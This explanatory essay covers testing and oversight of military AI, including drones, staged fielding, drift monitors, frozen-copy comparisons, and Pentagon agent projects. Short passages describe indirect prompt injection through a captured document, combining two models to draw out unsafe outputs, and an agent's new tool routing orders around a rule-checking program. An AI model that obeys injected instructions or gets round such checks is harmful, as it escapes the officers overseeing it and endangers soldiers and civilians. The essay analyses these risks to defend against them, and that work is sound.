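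Courts have split over the government's designations of Anthropic. In August a federal court in California ruled for the company on a designation under one law and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against it for speaking out. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, under another law, by two votes to one. The majority held that this law does not require the company to have bad intentions. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed model, but the judges considered it enough that the company trains the model and could in theory send updates.

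The judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, so the ruling does not establish that Claude is unreliable. Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider in October (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). No decision appears to have become public by early December.

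War on the Rocks sees problems with letting a company decide how the military may use a model, but argues that the Pentagon's weak testing capacity undermines its claim that it alone should decide.

### What divides the two sides

Both sides want weapons that work, and both accept that some faults will reach the field. An invented example shows what they would have to disagree about. Suppose a new drone has an 80% chance of working and saving four soldiers' lives a month, and a 20% chance of having a hidden fault that causes six deaths a month until the army notices and withdraws it. A three-month test would certainly find the fault. Compared with testing first, fielding the drone at once saves an expected 0.8 × 4 × 3 = 9.6 lives, but loses an expected 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 lives for each month the fault stays hidden.

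| Time until the army notices the fault | Expected lives saved by fielding at once |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 8.4 |
| 8 months | 0 |
| 24 months | −19.2 |

The army should field the drone now if soldiers will notice a fault within weeks, but test it first if the fault could stay hidden for two years. The strategy's promise of feedback within days depends on the assumption that faults will show up quickly, while Schmidt and Guertin warn about flaws that stay hidden.

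Which case applies depends on whether use produces data that anyone can learn from. A drone crash is easy to notice, but a missed tank is not, because the soldiers who die in the ambush look like ordinary losses to the enemy. Suppose a fault in the drone's recogniser causes one deadly error in 1,000 flights, the unit makes 50 flights a day, and people trace only one such error in 20 to the drone. The first error comes after about 20 days, but the army learns of the fault only after about 400. It could find the fault sooner by checking a random sample of the drone's answers, but not by counting how often soldiers use the drone, since they would go on using it. An army that won't pay for those checks cannot fairly claim that it will learn from use.

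The sides also disagree about how much a quick repair helps. If a language model misfiles a report, an officer can find the report and the vendor can correct the model, so little harm remains. If a drone attacks a bus, new software may arrive that night, but it can only prevent another attack. The argument from fast updates is therefore strong for office software and staff tools, fairly good for unarmed reconnaissance, and poor for weapons that fire without a person's approval.

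Less testing can also change who carries the risk. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," Hegseth said in November 2025. That makes sense if acquisition risk means wasted money, such as buying 1,000 drones that turn out to be useless. But a fault that more testing would have caught is an operational risk, and it falls on the soldiers who use the drone and the civilians near its targets. The civilians have no say in whether it is used. The soldiers may still prefer an imperfect drone to none, but they can make that choice only if someone has told them what is wrong with it.

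### Getting both speed and evidence

The easiest improvement is to bring in testers at the start. If the recogniser's contract gives testers access to the data and the model from the first day, the army avoids the negotiations over access that sometimes took Air Force testers a year. Testers can also point out untestable requirements before anyone builds to them. But people who helped shape a system may be reluctant to fail it, so a separate team should run the final test.

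Automation helps most where the right answer is already known. At a tenth of a second per picture, a computer can run an image recogniser on 100,000 labelled pictures in under three hours, so testers could run every new version on the full set overnight. The Army's test command also has digital models of its vehicle ranges, where it can run far more trials than on the ground and include weather that did not occur during the live tests. Schmidt and Guertin support such tools but find few examples of automation that amounts to real operational testing. They warn that cutting human testers before the tools are reliable could leave the military with neither the testers nor reliable tools.

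For tasks that need human judgment, the number of testers matters as much as the deadline. At half an hour per plan, two officers can score plans for 640 different convoys in 20 eight-hour working days. If none contains a serious error, the rate of such errors is below about 0.5% with 95% confidence. Ten officers could score 3,200 plans and bring that limit below 0.1%. A 30-day deadline can therefore allow a respectable test of a planning tool if enough testers get the model promptly. The Pentagon has made that much harder by shortening the time and cutting the staff simultaneously.

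Staged fielding widens a system's use after good results in limited use, and the interim approvals in the counter-drone memorandum could work this way. Those results can also determine how large each stage should be. After *n* uses without a serious failure, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so the next *m* uses should bring no more than about 3*m*/*n* failures on average. An army that will risk one failure per stage can add *n*/3 uses each time. Starting from 300 clean test flights, it would need 18 stages to reach a total of 50,000, even if nothing went wrong. An army that can tolerate ten failures per stage would need four. The rule therefore lets the use of a tool whose mistakes are easy to undo grow much faster than the use of a weapon whose mistakes kill. It works only if conditions stay similar and someone notices the failures.

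The Army is trying part of this approach with target recognition for drones. ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* reports that engineers adapted the software with a working unit and are now combining it with software for groups of drones before a live flight test in Arizona. The article gives no recognition rates. A unit that helped adjust the software should not be the only one to judge it.

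A larger attempt began on 30 September 2026, when Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare a new command for autonomous warfare. The project will try out a purchasing process that connects operators, developers and manufacturers and emphasises rapid testing and fielding. The National Law Review expects one joint task force to handle operational testing, training and deployment. That should help get faults found in testing fixed sooner. But the people ordered to deploy a weapon would also be responsible for testing whether it works, so someone outside the task force should receive the final test results before deployment begins.

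## Does the evidence still hold when the system changes?

A tank recogniser that passed its tests in March may be a different system by September. Suppose its developer has retrained it, the army has bought a better camera, and the enemy has sent a new armoured vehicle to the front. After each change, testers have to work out which March results still apply.

### A retrained model, a new camera and a new enemy vehicle

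Retraining can make a recogniser better on average but much worse at recognising one kind of object. Suppose the old and new versions label the same 5,000 pictures. The old version gets 4,500 right and the new one 4,600, so accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. But of the 300 pictures that show towed guns, the old version gets 270 right and the new one only 190, so a unit that hunts enemy artillery should keep the old version.

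Testers find such losses through regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change to check whether anything got worse. This comparison takes fewer pictures if both versions label the same ones. In the earlier example of a vendor's update, testers needed about 680 separate trials of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85%. If both versions label the same set, and 7% of the labels go from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, about 280 pictures give the same chance.

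If the drone gets a new camera, the stored pictures become less useful, because a good score on them shows only that the model works with the old camera. The army could mount both cameras on one drone and fly it over the same vehicles, which again allows a direct comparison.

When the enemy brings a new vehicle, the drone itself hasn't changed, so the test results for older vehicles still hold. But the army doesn't know how well the drone recognizes the new vehicle until testers can try it on pictures or a copy. If the developer then adds the new vehicle to the training data, the model changes, and testers have to recheck the older vehicles.

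The mission can change as well. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings. Aircrews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. An autonomous aircraft has no crew to make that kind of adjustment. If it navigates by GPS and its testers never jammed the signal, their results are weak evidence of how it would perform in a war where the enemy jams it.

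### Deciding which tests to repeat

Testers can avoid repeating everything by asking what each change could affect:

| Original test | Model retrained | New camera | New battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling stored pictures | Repeat in full | Repeat with pictures from the new camera | Skip |
| Flights over vehicles | Repeat some | Repeat most | Skip |
| Soldiers using the recogniser | Repeat if it makes different kinds of error | Repeat if the video looks different | Skip |
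| Radio link | Skip | Repeat if the video needs more bandwidth | Skip |
| Flight time | Repeat if the model uses more power | Repeat, because the weight has changed | Repeat |

A plan to repeat some of the test flights needs to specify how many. Suppose the original test had 76 flights in each of 12 conditions, or 912 in all. The retrained recogniser first labels stored pictures from all 12 conditions overnight. It does as well as before in nine of them and worse in fog, at dusk and against netted tanks. The team then flies the full 76 flights in each of those three conditions and ten in each of the others, a total of 318. If the recogniser misses the tank on two or more of the ten flights in any condition, the team flies the remaining 66 in that condition.

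The ten flights are a check on the stored pictures. They give the team an 85% chance of noticing if the success rate in one condition has fallen to 70%, but only a 26% chance if it has slipped from 99% to 90%. The team therefore relies on the stored pictures to reveal small losses, which saves 594 flights. That is reasonable for an unarmed drone, but for an armed one the army should probably fly all 912.

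Engineers can also design software so that fewer changes need extensive tests. The guidebook recommends code isolation, which separates critical software, such as flight control, from everything else. A new colour scheme for the operator's map then needs only a brief check. Code isolation costs more at the start and requires a modular design. It also can't separate how a neural network recognises one vehicle from how it recognises another.

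### Noticing changes that nobody announced

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs or behaviour that makes earlier test results less informative. It can happen without a software update, for example when snow falls, the lens gets scratched, or the enemy repaints its vehicles.

The easiest way to look for a change in the inputs is to compare recent ones with the test data. Suppose 10% of the test pictures had low contrast, but 60 of 200 pictures from this week (30%) do. Chance alone would rarely push the share above 15%, so the inputs have almost certainly changed. This check doesn't require anyone to know what the new pictures show, but it can't establish whether accuracy has fallen, since the recogniser may still work well on low-contrast pictures.

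Suppose the recogniser's precision in tests was 90%. To see whether it has fallen, the army checks 100 alarms against later photographs each month and orders new tests if 80 or fewer were right. If precision is still 90%, the check will trigger unnecessary tests about once in 500 months. If it has fallen to 75%, the army has a 90% chance of noticing in the first month.

The Department of Defense manual requires programme managers to set such triggers for operational testing after fielding, but leaves the numbers to each programme. Test strategies must also include a plan for monitoring changes in the design or environment. The manual lists new sensors, new data feeds and changing threats among the reasons to evaluate a system again.

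A badly designed monitor can miss a slow decline. Suppose precision falls by one point a week, and software compares each week with the average of the previous four. The difference is at most 2.5 points, so an alarm set at five points never sounds, even after precision has dropped from 90% to 70%. A comparison with the original 90% would set it off in the fifth week. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend pairing a monitor that updates its own baseline with a fixed reference.

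#### Going back to an earlier version

The manual also requires testers to support ways of returning to an earlier version or a safer mode if a fielded system performs badly. Returning to an earlier version works well when an update caused the problem, but not when conditions have changed. If the enemy has a new camouflage net, last month's model will probably miss the tanks under it too. The old model may also never have run with the new camera. The army has to keep the whole earlier configuration, including settings and supporting software, and practise switching back before it needs to.

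Systems that keep learning in service are even harder to test, because the results describe them only as they were when tested. The guidebook describes a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and teaches itself to avoid brown surfaces, which could be disastrous on a dirt road. Such a system may also forget how to handle rare emergencies, because everyday use gives it no practice. The army can switch off learning between tests, or repeat a fixed set of emergency tests at regular intervals. Many agents don't retrain themselves this way, but what they store in memory can still change their behaviour.

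### Why agents weaken the usual assumptions

Richard, Frase and colleagues studied this problem in August 2026. They took 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO ones, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They then identified eight assumptions that these practices make about the system under test, and argued that agents weaken all of them:

| What testers assume | What makes it doubtful for an agent |
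|---|---|
| They can sort possible behaviour into classes and try examples of each | The agent composes new sequences of actions during use |
| They can specify the inputs in advance | The agent chooses which sources to consult |
| The connected tools and systems stay the same | Tools and other agents may join later |
| Repeated trials are independent results from a stable process | Early steps affect later ones, and memory can link trials |
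| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour without a new version |
| The goal stays fixed | The agent reorders priorities as events unfold |
| Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Agents send each other messages that nobody specified |
| An operator can understand the system and intervene in time | The agent changes, delegates work and acts quickly |

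If these assumptions fail, accurate results from a test that met every rule may not support a conclusion about the agent in service.

Sorting a system's behaviour into classes can hide important differences. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that recommends where to send military units. One recommendation moves a maintenance unit between two support areas. Another removes the unit that protects the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Both are "unit reassignments", so a tester who tries only one example from that class could easily miss the dangerous one.

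An agent that chooses its own inputs makes experiments harder to interpret. Suppose testers want to know how bad weather affects an agent that tracks ships. In bad weather, the agent switches from aircraft video to radar reports, and its accuracy falls. The testers can't tell how much of the fall came from the weather and how much from the change of source. Material the agent retrieves can also contain hidden instructions, an attack called indirect prompt injection. A captured document might include a line telling the agent to ignore a certain bridge, and a check of the file's format would not catch it.

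New tools can make an agent more dangerous even if its model stays the same. A convoy planner that can only read the truck database may produce a bad plan, but once someone lets it send orders, it can dispatch the trucks. The number of tool combinations to test also grows quickly, from ten pairs with five tools to 190 pairs with 20.

Memory is the clearest case of test evidence going out of date without warning. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that keeps a picture of the situation at sea from one watch to the next. It stores its own guesses alongside sensor reports, and the officer taking over can't tell which is which. A guess that a ship was "probably a tanker" might pass for fact two days later. The software version is unchanged, so nothing prompts a retest. Clearing the memory every night would restore the system that testers approved but also remove a feature the unit wanted.

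Changes in an agent's goals are just as hard to judge from outside. An agent may recommend moving fuel from one brigade to another because new intelligence justifies it or because it misread the commander's intent, and the recommendation looks the same in both cases.

In a team of agents, each member can do its own job properly while the combined plan fails. For example, agents planning supplies, strikes and reconnaissance may each assume that friendly forces will be in a different place. Security can fail in a similar way. In an experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker who combined two supposedly safe models obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time, compared with less than 3% for either model alone. The experiment did not involve a military system, but it is a good reason for testers to attack the whole team as well as its members.

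Richard and colleagues inferred these problems from how agents and test methods work, without testing any agents themselves. Secret programmes may have solutions that public documents omit. Human staff officers also choose sources, remember past events and change priorities, and armies manage this with training, supervision and limited authority. An army can copy an agent and test the copy a thousand times, which it can't do with an officer, but a thousand copies in service may all make the same mistake.

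### What testers can still claim

No existing method supports a claim as broad as "this agent plans convoys safely". Richard and colleagues think that testers could support narrower claims, if the methods mature:

- The agent is acceptable for one stated role, such as ranking routes for convoys of up to 20 trucks on mapped roads.
- Testers can recognise unsafe steps even when the final plan looks good.
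- Software checks dangerous actions against written rules before they take effect.
- The variation between runs stays within measured limits.

Developers of self-driving cars already define roles like the one in the first claim by listing the roads, speeds and weather a car is designed for. Military conditions are harder to list because an enemy is trying to create new ones. To support the second claim, testers have to read the record of an agent's steps as well as its answer. An agent might choose a good route after guessing a bridge's weight limit, and its next guess could be wrong. Reviewing every step takes experts a lot of time.

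The claim about written rules is the most useful one when systems keep changing. Suppose a separate program blocks every movement order that lacks an officer's approval. Testers can examine that program directly, and the result still holds after the agent gets a new model or six months of memories, as long as every order must pass through the program. A new tool that sends orders by another route would bypass it. The method suits simple prohibitions much better than goals such as "choose a sensible route", which nobody can write as an exact rule.

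Several of the ten claims that Richard and colleagues set out depend on less proven methods. To find out why an agent's behaviour changed, for example, testers can replay recorded replies from its tools and alter one item in its memory at a time. If the agent avoids a bridge in 45 of 50 runs with a certain note in memory and in five of 50 without it, the note is almost certainly responsible. But testers can trace a bad note to its source only if the agent records where each note came from, and few systems do.

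Correcting an agent is difficult for the same reason. An officer may delete the agent's note that a bridge is closed, but a summary based on the note, another agent's copy of it and a booking for the longer route may all remain. Researchers have proposed ways to track and repair whatever depended on the deleted note, but the repairs may come too late in a fast-moving operation.

For teams of agents, testers can insert known errors into the messages between agents to see how far the errors spread, and can retest the whole team whenever a member joins. But it is hard to measure whether a change has helped. In a review that Richard and colleagues cite, the effects reported for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the normal variation between runs. Much of the research on all these methods is still in preprints, and nobody has validated the methods in command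 and control.

### Comparing the agent with a frozen copy

When an authority approves an agent, testers can save a copy of its model, settings and starting memory. They then periodically give the fielded agent and the saved copy the same sample of real tasks and compare the results. The copy must not be able to send real orders. The army also has to hold the model's files itself, since a vendor may withdraw the old version.

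Testing two more combinations can show what caused a difference. Suppose the agent has been in service for six months and has received one model update, and testers measure these success rates:

| | Starting memory | Memory after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Approved model | 90% | 81% |
| Updated model | 92% | 83% |

The fielded agent succeeds 83% of the time and the frozen copy 90%. The full table shows that the accumulated memory lowers the success rate by nine percentage points with either model, so the army should repair the memory and keep the update. Testers who saw only the first two figures might blame the update and restore the old model, which would lower the fielded agent's rate to 81%.

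For these comparisons, testers would need about 200 independent tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 80%, though fewer may do if both versions tend to fail the same tasks. Testers also have to judge the answers, because a different answer may be an improvement. For example, the fielded agent may avoid a bridge because its memory includes the fact that the bridge collapsed. The comparison detects only changes in the agent, so it would miss an enemy trick that fools both versions equally.

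### Staged fielding and expiry dates

Staged fielding can expand what an AI agent is allowed to do, as well as how often units use it. The US Army's cyber command is doing this with agents that help defend its networks. According to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*, a task force created in April 2026 trained agents for roles such as data engineering and first let them work in an isolated environment. The agents later moved onto the Army's part of the military network, where human operators check their work and retrain them before the next task. The command plans to loosen the restrictions step by step.

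Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that none of the agents had yet strayed. The published account doesn't say how much work they had done, so it's hard to judge how reassuring this is. By the zero-failure rule, a clean record over 30 independent tasks would only put the failure rate below about 10%. Retraining also makes each agent a new system to test, and good behaviour under tight restrictions is weak evidence of how an agent will behave when they are loosened.

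Test evidence can also have an expiry date. Suppose testers show that an agent's success rate is at least 92%, the requirement is 85%, and similar agents have lost up to two points a month. At that rate, the seven-point margin would last three and a half months, so the authority might let the approval expire after three. A new tool can change the agent suddenly, so the approval should also lapse before then if someone connects an untested tool, if the memory grows beyond the size tested, or if the agent falls too far behind its frozen copy.

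Richard and colleagues look to other industries for ways to handle changes to an approved system. Aviation and nuclear power offer models for reopening an approval when a system's behaviour changes. The US Food and Drug Administration lets medical device makers agree a limited range of future changes in advance, so they don't need a new approval for each one. Similarly, an army could approve monthly map updates for a convoy planner in advance but require new tests for any tool that sends orders.

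An expiry date has little effect unless something happens when it arrives. For example, the agent could keep answering questions but lose its permission to send messages until testers renew the evidence. A named official should be responsible for the decision, including any short extension during an operation. The hardest part is choosing how much change should trigger new tests or withdrawal. Richard and colleagues call this a primary unresolved issue.

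### The Pentagon's Agent Network

Agent Network will test these ideas. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, published on 25 June 2026, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The Pentagon's chief AI office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. Palantir, which makes the Maven software, and a newer company called Lumbra are helping to build it. The department says the network does not select or strike targets by itself, and promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding.

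The Defense Department's agent network project will start with military decision-making and predictive targeting, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. The broader aim is to offer agents over a common network so that units don't have to build their own. Many units could then share the test results for one agent, which could make testing more efficient. But a bad update could reach all of them at once, and each new agent could change how the others behave.

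No success rates or other test results for Agent Network appear to have become public by early December 2026, nor do any operating limits or rules for retesting. The announcement doesn't mention whether the agents keep a memory between tasks. The department may well have secret results, but outsiders can't yet check whether it has kept its promise. The department's manual lists retest triggers, but it doesn't cover agents built on language models.

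The project continues under a renamed office. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the renaming does not affect existing programmes.

Agent Network's role could change. A Bloomberg report republished by NDTV describes a revision of US targeting doctrine, approved in April, that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If Agent Network moved from offering options to starting actions, it would need new tests even if the software stayed the same, because an officer can reject a bad option before anything happens, while someone monitoring an action has to notice the mistake and stop it in time.

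### Does monitoring turn users into test subjects?

One could object that continuous monitoring makes soldiers subjects of an experiment they never agreed to. They can't easily refuse to use an agent their commander has adopted, and they suffer the consequences of its mistakes. Officials may also be more willing to field a system before it is ready if they can promise to keep monitoring it.

The usual reply is that some evidence can be gathered only once a system is in service. The Department of Defense guidebook notes that complex systems often can't be tested completely beforehand, and that many of the most harmful failures are very rare. After six months in a real headquarters, an agent's memory will also contain things that no test team thought to include. If the army fields the agent without monitoring it, soldiers face the same risks as they would with monitoring, but the army learns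 less from what goes wrong.

The reply justifies monitoring, but not skipping tests that could have been done earlier. Testers can find out before fielding whether a convoy planner checks the weight limits of bridges. They can also imitate part of the memory it would build up over months of use by feeding it six months of messages from past exercises in a few days. The objection is right if the army leaves such questions for soldiers to answer in combat.

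The army should tell users which parts of the agent's behaviour are still uncertain, give them a quick way to report problems, and let someone outside the unit suspend the agent. Civilians near a target have none of these protections, so an army has a much weaker case for learning about the agent while it is in use when its mistakes could kill them.
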